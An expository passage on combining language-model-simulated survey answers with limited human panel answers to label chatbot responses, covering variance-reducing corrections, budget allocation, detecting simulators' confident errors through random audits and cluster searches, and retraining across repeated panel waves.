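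| Questions where the best λ was zero | 26 | 40 |

Most of the gain came from moving human answers between questions, which accounts for 7.8 of the 11.4 points in the first survey and 9.0 of the 10.5 in the second. The simulated answers themselves contributed little. The best policy was to ignore them on 26 of the 68 behavioural questions and 40 of the 133 political ones. The political ones included the presidential vote, five of the eight items on Ukraine and seven of the nine on Gaza, where the model gave nearly the same answer for everybody. But on whether someone was registered to vote, the best λ was 0.49.

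Trusting the simulator fully (λ = 1) raised the variance for 37 of the 68 behavioural questions and left it about the same for another 21. With the best λ for each question, the variance fell by only 4.1% on average, which is what a correlation of about 0.2 between simulated and real answers would produce.

An appendix to the paper suggests that the simulator contributes even less. Neyman's rule with the true human variances and plain averages, without a language model, cut the error on the behavioural questions by 10.5%, compared with 14.5% for the oracle, which used the simulator as well as possible. In a real survey the human variances are unknown too, so a fairer comparison would predict them from past surveys in the same way as the difficulties.

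In the political result, some of the 9 points probably came from the question weights rather than from predicting difficulty. Ye and Yoganarasimhan gave each of 40 parent questions the same total weight, so an item that shares its parent with eight others counts a ninth as much as a question that stands alone. The rule used these weights, but the even split did not. Suppose 21 questions stand alone, as the mix of formats suggests, and the other 19 have about six items each. Using the weights would then cut the error by about 15% even if every item were equally difficult. Real difficulties vary, so the actual effect may be smaller or larger.

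### Is a tenth worth the trouble?

An error reduction of 11.4% means a pollster needs about 11% fewer human answers for the same precision. If the developer in the running example pays $2 an answer, her 5,000 answers cost $10,000 and she saves about $1,100, which wouldn't pay for building the prediction model. A pollster who spends $56,000 on respondents in each of 20 surveys a year would save more than $100,000 a year, and she would already have the archive of past answers that the method requires.

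However, she would have to change how she runs the survey. Panels usually pay people per questionnaire, so she saves money only if different people answer different modules. The method seems to suit this arrangement. When Ye and Yoganarasimhan grouped the 68 questions into 14 modules, the errors in the predicted difficulties partly cancelled, and using the predictions achieved 95% of the oracle's gain.

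The gain also depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. Artificially doubling the spread of difficulties on a logarithmic scale raised the error reduction from 10.6% to 20.9%. The gain is therefore larger for a survey that mixes factual items with contested judgments than for a set of similar moral dilemmas.

Before building anything, the developer could try Neyman's rule with the simulator's own predicted shares. If the models predict a share *p*, she gives the case answers in proportion to √(p(1 − p)). This adds no expense, but errors in the models' predictions lead to a poor allocation. The companionship case (C), for which the models predict 95% approval, would get fewer than half as many answers as the assisted-dying case (A). It should get almost as many as A, because the panel's real approval is 60%.

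### How many people is a simulator worth?

Rectification assumes that people will answer every question. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) examines what a pollster can learn from a simulator about a question that nobody has answered. Simulated answers are cheap enough that she could generate 100,000 and report a tiny margin of error, but it would apply to the simulator's average, not the public's. In the paper's illustration, 40% of people would say yes and the simulator's rate is 60%. The interval is too wide to be useful with six or fewer simulated answers, and it no longer contains the true 40% with 18 or more.

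One method sets the number of simulated answers, *k*, using similar questions that people have already answered. For each possible *k*, it builds an interval from the first *k* simulated answers to each question and counts how often the human average falls outside. It then uses the largest *k* at which the intervals miss the human average rarely enough. The intervals are somewhat wider than standard ones, and dividing *k* by the widening factor gives the simulator's *effective human sample size*.

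To see why it has this name, imagine the simulator as a call centre where a randomly chosen member of a hidden pool of real people answers each call. Calling thousands of times reveals what the pool thinks, but the pool may be too small to match the population closely. For yes/no questions with shares near 50%, a simulator that is typically off by 10 percentage points is about as accurate as a random sample of 25 people, which has a standard error of 10 points. One that is typically off by 5 points is about as accurate as a sample of 100.

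Huang and colleagues tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 mini, on 385 opinion questions from Pew's panel and 412 school mathematics questions. The intervals missed about as often as intended, or less often. The models' worth varied considerably by model and by subject.

The guarantee holds on average across questions, so a simulator worth 25 people overall can still be far off on a particular case. It is also weaker with few calibration questions. If the developer calibrates on the 40 randomly chosen cases from her audit and aims for intervals that are right 90% of the time, the theorem guarantees only about 68%.

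A simulator that is typically 10 points off and predicts the same answer for everyone is worth nothing under rectification, but 25 people under Huang and colleagues' method. Their method uses the simulator's record on earlier questions as evidence about the next one, while the only evidence rectification uses is human answers to the question itself. A developer with five human answers per case has little choice but to rely on the record, though she doesn't need it if she has several hundred.

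### One correction for everybody

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, studied how to use a small set of human answers, 100 per question. They simulated answers to three questions: how many calories people ate in a day, whether their standard of living is better than their parents' was, and how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. They used four simulation methods, two based on prompts and two on fine-tuning.

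Without correction, the estimates were off by 35 to 86% on average, depending on how the researchers had built the simulator. With correction and the best λ, they were off by 3 to 5%. Nearly all of this improvement came from the 100 human answers. The simulated answers raised the effective number of human answers by only 1 to 7% on average, and by 14% in the best single result. With λ fixed at 1, they lowered it by 32 to 43%, so the pollster would have done better without them. Krsteski and colleagues also found that, under a fixed budget, most human answers should go to correction rather than fine-tuning.

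Applying one correction to the whole population can make predictions worse for some groups, as it did for women in the 2025 results that Tigre and Souto cite. Suppose a simulator overstates approval by 10 points among the 80% of panelists under 65 and understates it by 5 points among the 20% who are 65 or older. Its overall estimate is 7 points too high. Subtracting 7 points from every prediction corrects the overall estimate and cuts the younger group's error to 3 points, but it raises the older group's error from 5 points to 12.

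Krsteski and colleagues report that as few as 100 answers could bring estimates for both subgroups and the population to within 5% of the truth. But a group's own correction is imprecise when few of its members answer. If 20 of 100 respondents are over 65 and split evenly on a yes/no question, the share answering yes has a standard error of 11 points, compared with 5 for the whole sample.

The square-root rule can account for groups if the pollster treats each pairing of a question and a group as a separate question. If the older fifth of the population matters as much as everyone else combined and is equally hard to predict, it should get half of the answers. This makes the figure for the whole population less precise.

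### Buying human and simulated answers together

Broska, Howes and van Loon's *mixed subjects design* (2025) treats simulated answers as observations in addition to human ones. According to Ye and Yoganarasimhan, the design finds the best mix of human and simulated answers for a single estimate using *power analysis*, the standard way to calculate the sample size needed to detect an effect.

The trade-off follows from the variance formula in Krsteski and colleagues:

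variance = λ² × variance of ŷ / N + variance of (y − λŷ) / n,

where *N* is the number of simulated people beyond the *n* real ones. Say a human answer costs $2, a simulated one costs 1 cent, and both real and simulated answers split evenly. If they correlate at 0.5, the best use of $1,000 is about 480 human answers and 3,900 simulated ones. The standard error is then 2.0 points, compared with 2.2 if the pollster spends everything on 500 people. This is as precise as a survey of about 615 people. At a correlation of 0.2, closer to the average in the behavioural-economics data, the simulated answers add barely 1% to the effective sample.

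### Many questions or many people

The square-root rule gives every question some human answers, because A/n grows without limit as *n* falls towards zero. If the developer applied it to all 1,000 cases, she would have about five answers for each, far too few to estimate λ. Ye and Yoganarasimhan recommend setting a minimum number of answers per question. She therefore has to decide first how many cases should get their own human estimate, which depends on what she wants to know.

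The table compares three ways to spend her 5,000 answers. Its figures hold if the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 15 points across cases, the panel is evenly split, and she picks the cases and the people at random. The last column is for the corrected average over all 1,000 cases.

| Design | Standard error for one case that people judged | Standard error for the overall average |
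|---|---|---|
| 50 cases, 100 people each | 0 points | 2.1 points |
| 200 cases, 25 people each | 9 points | 1.1 points |
| 1,000 cases, 5 people each | 22 points | 0.7 points |

The best way to estimate the overall average is to ask a few people about each of many cases. The errors of individual panelists cancel across cases, and there is no need to guess how the simulator did on cases that nobody judged. Deciding what the chatbot should do in a particular case requires many people's answers on that case. If the simulator's estimate is as accurate as 25 people's answers, adding five human answers cuts the typical error for a case from 10 points to only about 9.

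The accuracy of the 1,000-case design also depends on who answers. If the same five panelists judged every case and people's general leniency varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, their average would typically be off by 4.5 points, and adding cases would not reduce that error. Giving each of the 100 panelists a different random set of 50 cases avoids this without requiring more answers.

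## Cases where the simulator is confidently wrong

In the companionship case (C), a chatbot keeps reminding a lonely user that it is a machine. The simulator's prediction here is a *confident error*, meaning that it is wrong but has little uncertainty. All three models predict about 95% approval, but only 60% of the panel would approve.

Researchers who study classifiers call a confident mistake an *unknown unknown*. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, take the term from a 2015 paper by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost and contrast it with a *known unknown*, a mistake that the model makes with low confidence. Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024), in *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, define an unknown unknown as a wrong label that the model predicts with confidence of at least some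 threshold τ. A predicted share needs its own definition because it is almost never exactly right. In the running example, a case is a confident error if the three models' predictions are within 10 points of each other and their average is more than 20 points from the panel's share.

Lakkaraju and colleagues illustrate the cause with the example of a classifier trained on photographs of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour alone separates the two groups, so the classifier may rely on colour and ignore noses and whiskers. It will then label a white dog a cat with high confidence. In case C, the models may likewise rely on a single cue, the honesty of the reminder.

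Some confident errors are normal. If a calibrated simulator labels 40 cases of one kind with 95% confidence, about two of the labels will be wrong. Twelve wrong labels would mean the simulator is overconfident about that kind of case. Maurer and Bennette criticize an earlier search method for valuing every confident mistake equally, whatever the model's confidence was. A developer learns most from the kinds of case where mistakes are far more common than the stated confidence implies.

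### Why routing by uncertainty misses them

The reason takes five steps:

1. The router sends cases to people in order of an uncertainty score.
2. It calculates the score from the simulator's own predictions, such as their entropy or the spread between models.
3. In a confident error, those predictions are nearly certain and nearly agree, so the score is low.
4. The panel's time runs out before the case reaches the top of the list.
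5. Without a human answer, nothing contradicts the prediction, so the case will probably rank just as low in the next round.

The same problem affects BALD, the rule that measures how much one answer would reveal about which model is right, because it assumes that one of them is. If the developer asked one panelist about case C and he disapproved, Bayes' rule would raise her trust in the model that predicts 93% approval from 33% to 47%, but the combined prediction would fall only from 95.0% to 94.5%. Even if all 100 panelists answered and 40 disapproved, the combined prediction could not drop below 93%, because no model in the committee predicts less. She would have to set the models aside and use the panel's answers directly.

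Only the second step can be disputed. The developer can build a score from something other than the simulator's predictions, such as human answers on randomly chosen cases, older polls or a different kind of model. Adding another language model helps only if its mistakes differ from the simulator's.

### Answers narrower than people's

Pew Research Center's September 2026 study of digital twins contains many errors like case C. The table compares the twins with real US adults, using Pew's figures. The last two rows come from Pew's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026).

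| Answer | Simulated | Real | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stands up for what he believes in" describes Donald Trump very or fairly well | 100% | 65% | 35 |
| China has been getting stronger | 100% | 62% | 38 |
| India has been getting stronger | 88% | 30% | 58 |
| Iran's influence has stayed the same | 92% | 33% | 59 |
| The First Amendment guarantees freedom of the press | 98% | 52% | 46 |
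| Protecting its members is a central focus of NATO | 99% | 56% | 43 |

Totals across the questions show the same pattern as these examples. On 47% of the simulated questions, at least one answer option got no responses, which did not happen on any question in the three real surveys. On opinion questions that offered "not sure", real respondents chose it 16% of the time and the twins 4%, although the twins had been told that it was realistic not to know about certain topics. On six of the 13 knowledge questions, at least 98% of the twins gave the right answer, while no more than three-quarters of real people answered any knowledge question correctly.

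The direction of the error depends on the model. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 tended to choose the middle of a scale, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which Pew Research Center ran on the same 6,700 panelists, favoured the ends. Both models predicted that nearly everyone would be concerned about the price of gasoline, compared with 68% of real adults, but GPT-5.1 predicted that most people would be "very" concerned and Opus predicted "somewhat" concerned.

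In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had ChatGPT answer as different personas. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) cites their work for the finding that such answers vary too little. It also cites 2025 work by Boelaert and colleagues on a "machine bias", in which answers lean strongly in one direction and vary little within a topic. The direction changes unpredictably from topic to topic, so a developer can't remove the bias by shifting every prediction the same way.

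Pew's results are narrow partly because each twin gave a single answer. Models that state percentages come closer to the real spread of opinion. The developer's three models do this, so they may make fewer confident errors than Pew's twins, but she can't tell how many fewer from surveys about politics and sleep.

### Good averages, wrong groups

A simulator can get the overall share right and still be confidently wrong about the groups within it. Morris and colleagues report that Verasight's simulated polls had an average error of 6.6 points for the whole population, but 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* describes an earlier company test that missed Trump's overall approval by about 4 points and his approval within subgroups by more than 10.

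The accuracy of Pew's twins also varied by group. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026) shows that the twins matched Democrats' approval of Trump to within 3 points in both January and April 2026. They put Republicans' approval at 88% both times, but the real figure was 72% in January and 69% in April. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) lists Republicans and Black adults among the groups for which the simulated surveys were especially error-prone.

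Verasight's and Pew's simulations erred in opposite directions. Morris and colleagues' model pulled every party towards an even split. Smith (2026) reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that Pew's twins tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic subgroups. The developer therefore needs human answers from those groups to tell whether her simulator makes them too alike or too different.

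Exaggerated differences are the better documented of the two. *When Synthetic Users Fail* tested four models on 10 questions from the General Social Survey in the United States and 16 questions from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. For nearly every combination of question and group, the models exaggerated how much of the variation in answers a person's characteristics explain. For confidence in banks, political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation among real Americans and up to about 67% among simulated ones. When used to choose which group to target with a product or policy, the models inflated the gaps between groups two- to fourfold and would have picked the wrong group in 50 to 72% of cases.

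The study also compared the models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same characteristics. On the US questions, no model beat the table. On the World Values Survey, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. The larger models stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest one. The prompts contained only demographic facts, so these results may not hold for simulators that also use a person's past answers.

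Suchecki and Florès gave their models a fuller profile of each person, including the person's values. They simulated 14,000 real people in 28 European countries and compared the simulated and real answers to 15 attitude questions. The profile explained 19% of the variation in the real answers. In the simulated answers, it produced variation equal to 62% of the total variation in the real answers with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% with GPT-5-mini. When the researchers removed the three facts that mattered most, the models relied on the next most relevant ones.

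A simulator that relies too heavily on panelists' profiles makes confident errors about individuals. Suppose half the panel is liberal and half is conservative, and 55% of the liberals and 45% of the conservatives approve of a response. If the simulator gives each liberal a 95% chance of approving and each conservative a 5% chance, it correctly predicts 50% approval overall. But its best guesses about individuals are right only 55% of the time, even though it assigns them 95% confidence. A developer who wants individual verdicts would see little uncertainty and not ask these people.

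Asking the model again won't reveal that it is confidently wrong. In Suchecki and Florès's test, answers from repeated runs varied only 12% as much as answers from real people with the same profile.

Newer models are not clearly better. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also scored 47 text-writing models on how closely their simulated employees resembled the real ones. In five of ten product lines, the newest release scored lower than an earlier one by more than chance would explain, and no newest release scored higher by that margin. The best model only matched a simple statistical model fitted to other employees' answers. This was one Lithuanian survey with sparse profiles, but it gives the developer no reason to expect the next release to remove the errors.

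### Drawing cases at random

An *audit* gathers human answers on cases drawn at random, whatever the simulator's confidence. It is the only detector that doesn't depend on a guess about where the errors are. If a share *r* of all cases are confident errors, the chance that *n* random cases include none is

(1 − r)ⁿ.

| Confident errors among all cases | Random cases for a 95% chance of meeting at least one | Panel answers, at ten per case |
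|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 590 |
| 2% | 149 | 1,490 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,990 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 5,980 |

The formula can also put an upper limit on the rate of confident errors. If the developer checks 300 random cases and finds none, she can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. If the pool has only 1,000 cases, she needs slightly fewer checks than the table shows. For example, if 20 of those cases are confident errors, 138 checks give her about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

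The audit of 40 cases with 25 panelists each would work for training an error predictor, but it is less suitable for finding confident errors. If the simulator is confidently wrong on 2% of cases, the audit would have a 55% chance of including at least one of them. Spreading the same 1,000 answers over 100 cases would raise that chance to 87%.

A check needs several panelists, because one answer gives almost no information about the share of people who approve. Suppose the simulator predicts 95% approval, ten people answer, and the developer flags the case if too few approve. The table shows how often she would flag a case like C, where real approval is 60%, and a case where it is 95%.

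| Flag the case if this many approve | Flags a case like C | Wrongly flags a case truly at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or fewer | 99% | 40% |
| 8 or fewer | 95% | 9% |
| 7 or fewer | 83% | 1% |

Flagging a case when eight or fewer of the ten answers agree with the simulator is a reasonable rule. It flags a case with 85% agreement nearly half the time, although a 10-point error is too small to count as a confident error. These figures treat the ten answers as independent draws. Drawing ten different people from a panel of 100 makes the test slightly more accurate.

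If 2% of cases are confident errors, an audit of 149 cases contains about three. If the true approval rate in the other cases is 95%, the rule flags about 15 cases, only three of which are real errors. The developer can put each flagged case to 15 more panelists and keep the flag only if 12 or fewer approve. This keeps 97% of cases like C and removes about 96% of the false flags. The second stage takes about 230 answers, which brings the total to roughly 1,700.

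The audit uses a third of the budget to correct three cases and leaves about 17 confident errors among the unchecked cases, so it is a poor way to repair labels. Its main use is to estimate how common the errors are, and even that estimate is rough, because three errors in 149 cases are compatible with a rate from about 0.4% to 6%. The developer can also use the audit's answers to remove the simulator's average error and to train an error predictor.

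With ten answers per case, the developer can't tell that the simulator is wrong about one group in one case. If 12 of the 100 panelists are Black, each case gets about one answer from them, but the whole audit gets about 180. The developer can compare the average approval in those answers with the simulator's prediction for the group, with a standard error of at most 4 points. This would be enough to detect an error as large as the one Pew found for Republicans, but only if the error runs in the same direction on most cases.

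### Searching where errors cluster

Lakkaraju and colleagues' method starts from the idea that confident errors are rarely scattered at random. If a classifier mislabels one white dog, it will probably mislabel others. The method has two stages, and it needs only the model's labels and confidence scores:

1. Collect the cases that the model assigned to one label with confidence above a threshold.
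2. Divide them into groups with similar features and similar confidence, and describe each group by a short rule, such as "mentions loneliness and has confidence above 90%".
3. Draw one case at random from each group and ask a person for the true label.
4. Give each check a payoff of 1 if it finds an error and 0 if it doesn't, minus a small charge for the cost of the label.
5. For each group, add the average payoff so far to a bonus that is larger for groups with few checks, and draw the next case from the group with the highest total.
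6. Repeat until the budget runs out.

Steps 3 to 6 form a *multi-armed bandit*, a standard method for dividing tries among options whose rewards are unknown. It balances returning to groups that have produced errors against trying groups about which little is known. Each check removes a case from its group, which makes old results less informative, so the method gives a past result less weight as the group empties. If a group had 39 unchecked cases after an earlier check and has 29 now, that result gets a weight of 29/39, or 74%.

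The researchers tested this on 10,000 film-review sentences, 10,000 subjective or objective sentences, 50,000 Amazon reviews, and 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs. They could check 20% of the confident cases. Errors were more concentrated in the method's groups than in random groups of the same sizes, as measured by entropy, which was 32 to 37% lower. On three of the four datasets, the bandit lost less potential payoff than every other bandit rule they tried. On the Amazon reviews, one other rule did slightly better. The full method also did better than checking cases at random, checking the least confident cases, or checking the cases least similar to the training data.

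The evidence is weaker for a panel than it looks. In three of the datasets, the researchers created the errors by removing certain kinds of example from the training data, so the errors were bound to cluster. The results also measure lost payoff rather than the number of errors found per label. Each check needed only one answer from someone who knew the true label, while a value-laden case needs ten panelists.

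A simpler rule works better when the budget is small. Suppose the developer sorts her 1,000 cases into 25 groups of 40 and has a budget of 100 checks, or 1,000 answers. After three checks in each group, Lakkaraju and colleagues' bonus would be about 1.7 for every group, larger than the highest possible payoff of 1, so their algorithm would use most of the remaining checks for exploring. She would do better to check three cases per group and then use the other 25 checks on the group with the most errors found.

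Suppose 20 cases are confident errors and 12 of them concern companionship, all in one group. Three checks in that group find at least one of the 12 about 67% of the time. If they do, the developer would find about nine errors in total, provided no other group draws her checks away. If they miss, she would find about one. A hundred random checks would find two. If the 20 errors were spread evenly over the groups, the search would also find about two, so she would lose little by trying it. The search depends on whether the groups match the way the simulator fails. For example, a group that mixes companionship with customer service would hide the cluster.

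Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, object that the bandit counts every error as equally valuable. A developer learns less about a model's limits from nine errors of the same kind than from five of different kinds. Their method gives more credit to sets of errors that represent more of the cases the model is likely to receive, and it outperformed the bandit approaches on four datasets. If the developer wants to correct as many wrong labels as possible among her 1,000 cases, she should count every error equally. Bansal and Weld's measure suits her better if she wants to know which subjects the simulator gets wrong.

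### Paying people to find errors

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost had people do the search. In their game, "Beat the Machine", players earned money for finding web pages that a classifier confidently got wrong. People can draw on experience that no grouping rule contains, so a player who has lived alone might see at once what is wrong with the chatbot in case C.

Maurer and Bennette object that the game needs many labels, which makes it a poor fit for a limited budget. The objection also applies to a panel, because only the panel can confirm a finder's claim that the public would reject a response, and checking each nomination takes ten answers. Still, checking nominations finds more errors per answer than checking random draws whenever more than 2% of the nominations are right. If one in five is right, each confirmed error requires 50 panel answers plus the finder's reward, compared with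 about 500 answers in a random audit.

The finders should not be panel members, because the panel's time is scarce. The developer should pay only for nominations that the panel confirms. Otherwise, people will nominate responses they simply dislike. She should also pay less for near copies of errors already found, or the first success will attract dozens of imitations. The main weakness is that finders notice only the errors they can imagine. If none of them knows how older conservatives feel about an issue, an error about that group will probably go unreported. The developer also can't use the nominations to estimate how common confident errors are, because they aren't a random sample.

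Once the developer has found a few errors, she can ask people or a language model to write similar examples. Lippmann and colleagues had people or GPT-3.5 write down what might have caused a confident mistake, then write new examples that would trigger the same mistake or a related one. They retrained two small models on these examples for three tasks, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. Confident errors fell by 22% with GPT-3.5's examples and by 16% with people's, which cost more than ten times as much. People did better on some tasks that were more familiar to them.

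The method would not transfer directly to value-laden cases, because whoever wrote an example also labeled it. A language model can write 20 variations on case C, but letting it decide whether the public would approve of each one would bring back the error the developer is trying to remove. She could have the model write the variations and the panel judge a sample of them.

### Past polls and other models

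Developers can check simulated answers against outside evidence without using panel time. For a question that has been polled before, the last real poll may be enough. Pew's twins put Trump's approval at 46% in both January and April 2026, but Pew's real polls found 37% and then 34%. Each time, Pew's previous poll was only 3 points off (40% in autumn 2025 and 37% in January), while the twins were off by 9 and 12. A developer who compared each simulated figure with the latest real one would have had good reason to doubt the twins.

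New cases have no earlier poll to check against, and a poll on a related question can mislead. Suppose a survey found that most people want chatbots to disclose that they are machines. The 95% prediction for case C would look plausible next to that result, but the survey didn't ask about hearing the reminder in every conversation.

The other source is a different model. Pew's comparison of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 shows how far this gets a developer. Their average errors were 11.4 and 13.3 points, and the questions on which GPT-5.1 came closest to real opinion were almost entirely different from those on which Opus did better. Disagreement between them therefore caught some confident errors:

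| Question | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 | Real | Would a gap of 20 points flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied with the way things are going in the country | 70% | 100% | 69% | Yes |
| Own side has been losing more often than winning | 63% | 100% | 63% | Yes |
| There are clear solutions to most big issues | 25% | 57% | 56% | Yes |
| Trump voters who approve of Trump | 99% | 97% | 84% | No |

The first two rows are confident errors by GPT-5.1 that Opus contradicts. In the third row, Opus is the one that is wrong, so the developer can't tell from a gap which model to believe, only that she should ask people. In the last row, both models overstate approval by at least 13 points, and comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

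A statistical model fitted to people's answers is a more independent check than another language model, because it did not learn from the same text. Even a very simple one, the lookup table in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, was more accurate than all four language models on the World Values Survey. But the table needs human answers to the same question, so the developer could use it for the assisted-dying case (A), if pollsters have asked about the issue, but not for the fraud-reporting case (B).

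### Dividing 5,000 answers

The detectors differ widely in how many answers they need and how many errors they find. The table assumes that 20 of the 1,000 cases are confident errors and that each check takes ten answers.

| Method | Panel answers | Confident errors found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing by spread between similar models | None for these cases | Almost none | Uses only the predictions that are wrong |
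| Random audit of 149 cases, with follow-up | About 1,700 | About 3 | Leaves most errors in place |
| Group search with 100 checks | 1,000 | About 9 if it hits a large cluster, 1 or 2 otherwise | Depends on how the cases are grouped |
| Paid nominations | 10 per nomination | 1 per 50 answers, if one nomination in five is right | Finds only errors that people can imagine |
| Past polls | 10 per contradiction | Errors on questions with a recent poll | New cases have none |
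| A different model | 10 per contradiction | Errors that the models don't share | Shared errors stay hidden |

Unsure cases still offer the most corrected labels per answer. In case B, the label has a one-in-three chance of being wrong, so three such cases include about one wrong label, and checking them with ten answers each takes 30 answers. A random audit uses about 500 answers for each confident error. If the developer cared only about correcting labels and knew that 2% of the confident ones were wrong, she would send unsure cases to the panel, least certain first, until the chance of a wrong label fell to 2%.

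But she doesn't know the rate before the audit. It could be 0.2% or 10%, and she can't work it out from the simulator's confidence. At 10%, an audit of 149 cases would find about 15 errors, or roughly one per 100 answers. She should then stop working down the list once the chance of error falls below 10% and spend the remaining answers on confident cases. This is the same threshold rule, except that she estimates the chance of error for confident cases from the panel's answers instead of the simulator.

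A reasonable split of the budget, if she has about 200 unsure cases and no grave ones, would be:

| Use | Cases | Answers per case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure cases | 200 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Random audit | 149 | 10 | 1,490 |
| Follow-up on flagged cases | About 15 | 15 | About 230 |
| Search near confirmed errors, nominations and contradictions | 128 | 10 | 1,280 |

About 30 of the audited cases will also be unsure ones, which saves around 300 answers that the developer can add to the search. The audit should come first, because its results determine how much the other uses are worth, and the errors it finds give the search a place to start. If the audit finds no confident errors, the developer can move most of the search money to the unsure cases, although there would still be a 5% chance of finding none if the true rate were 2%.

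If 20 of her cases are grave, putting each to the full panel takes 2,000 answers, and the rest of the plan has to shrink. She should still keep some of the audit, because without it she would have no evidence about the cases that the simulator is sure of, which are most of the pool. Auditing 60 cases would take 600 answers, and if she found no errors, she could rule out an error rate above about 5%.

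## Running the loop over repeated panel waves

The split of 5,000 answers covers a single *wave*, one round of questions to the panel. Once the answers come back, the developer can use them in several ways, each of which requires a different assumption.

| Use of the answers | What it changes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the simulated label | That case only | Enough people answered to settle the case, and they haven't changed their minds since |
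| Correct an average | The figure for all cases | She drew the cases with known chances and kept the answers out of the simulator |
| Retrain the simulator | Every later prediction | What holds for the answered cases also holds for the others |

A researcher can't use the same panel answers both to retrain a simulator and to measure its error. Suppose the simulator is 10 points too high on all 1,000 cases, and she fine-tunes it on 200 of them until it reproduces the panel's answers. If she then checks it on those 200 cases, she finds no error and makes no correction. The other 800 predictions may still be 10 points too high, which would leave the overall average 8 points too high.

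Krsteski and colleagues tried different ways of dividing 1,000 human answers from a dietary survey between fine-tuning and correction. The bias was lowest when a fifth of the answers went to fine-tuning. Larger shares tended to make the estimate more precise but also more biased. The researchers recommend fine-tuning on all the answers if the developer wants the best possible simulator and doesn't need a corrected average.

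Repeated waves ease this trade-off because the developer can use each wave's answers first to audit the simulator and then to train it. In January, she uses the answers to measure the current simulator's error and correct that month's average. She can then train on them and use February's audit to test the new simulator on cases it hasn't seen.

### Retraining on the hard cases

Routing by uncertainty fills the training data with cases the simulator was unsure about. In the earlier example, the simulator's approval predictions were 10 points too high on 800 confident cases and 10 points too low on 200 unsure ones. If people judge only the unsure cases, every training example shows a prediction that was too low. The simulator might then learn to predict 10 points more approval for everything. This would correct the unsure cases but raise the confident ones from 90% to 100%, when the panel's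 real figure is 80%. The overall average would rise from 82% to 92%, further from the true 76%.

That is an extreme outcome, since a large model might learn to raise only the kind of case it saw in training. A milder problem is that the cases a simulator is unsure about are often divisive, so training on them may lead it to predict division everywhere. Confident errors such as the companionship case (C) never enter the training data.

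The developer can reduce the skew by adding the random audit to the training data and weighting each case by the inverse of its chance of going to the panel. In her plan, all 200 unsure cases go to the panel, so each counts once. A confident case has about a 15% chance of being audited, so each of the roughly 119 audited confident cases counts 6.7 times. Together they count as about 800 cases, which restores the original mix. The weights also magnify any unusual answers in those 119 cases, so she should compare the retrained simulator with the old one before using it.

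### Answers that go stale

Human answers become less useful as opinions change. Pew Research Center's digital twins relied partly on answers from a 2025 survey, and they missed the fall in Donald Trump's approval. Pew notes that his actual approval had not been as high as the twins' estimate since the start of his second term. By April 2026, his actual approval had fallen 13 points, mostly because approval among Republicans had dropped from 84% to 69%.

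Old information is only one possible cause of error. More than 120 questions in Pew's three surveys had appeared on earlier surveys, and the twins' average error on them was 12 points regardless of how much opinion had changed. But a simulator that passed last year's audit can fail this year's because its information is out of date. Events can cause the same failure within weeks. After the conflict with Iran began in February 2026, 93% of simulated Republicans approved of the US strikes, compared with 67% of real ones. Morris and colleagues found that giving the model live news didn't help their simulated polls.

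The developer can keep old answers as labels for much longer than she can use them to correct an average. Trump's approval fell by a little under one point a month. If approval of chatbot responses drifted at that pace, an approval rate from 25 panelists would stay useful as a label for most of a year, because its standard error is about 9 points. The audit's estimate of the average error has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so drift would matter as much as chance within two months.

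A correction learned on one model can make another model's estimates worse. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) reports that 74% of real Republicans had a favourable view of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. The figure was 85% with Opus 4.6. With GPT-5.1, 63% had an *un*favourable view, so at most 37% could be favourable. A pollster who subtracted 11 points to correct Opus's figure, and kept doing so after switching to GPT-5.1, would turn an estimate at least 37 points too low into one at least 48 points too low.

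The developer can test a new model on her archive of recent audit answers without using panel time, as long as she never put those answers in its prompts or training data. She can't learn from the archive how the model does on new kinds of case, so she still has to run a fresh audit afterward.

### The GESIS hybrid panel

The most detailed plan for this kind of loop comes from GESIS, the German social science institute. In *Hybrid Panels*, Julia Romberg and four colleagues define a hybrid panel as a group of people and AI models that repeatedly contribute to surveys or labelling tasks. The labelling tasks make the plan similar to the running example. For instance, researchers could ask people about their attitude to populism and also have them judge whether short texts are populist.

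The plan has six phases:

1. Recruit people who are willing to work alongside AI models and let the models learn from their data.
2. Choose the models, preferably open ones whose training data and weights anyone can inspect, and document how the researchers use them.
3. Decide which answers to collect from which people and which to simulate. The researchers suggest borrowing methods from active learning here, including sampling by uncertainty.
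4. Run the survey, simulate the remaining answers, and correct the estimates with methods such as prediction-powered inference.
5. Fine-tune the models on the new answers or put those answers in the prompts.
6. Compare the models' predicted distributions with survey results that nobody has published yet, so that the models can't have seen them. The results guide the next wave.

The third phase could use *planned missingness*. Researchers divide the questionnaire into modules, give different people different modules, and have the models fill in the rest. Because the researchers choose what to leave out, the gaps don't depend on anyone's opinions. The modules rotate between waves, so each person may eventually answer all of them. The researchers can then compare the simulated answers with the same person's real ones.

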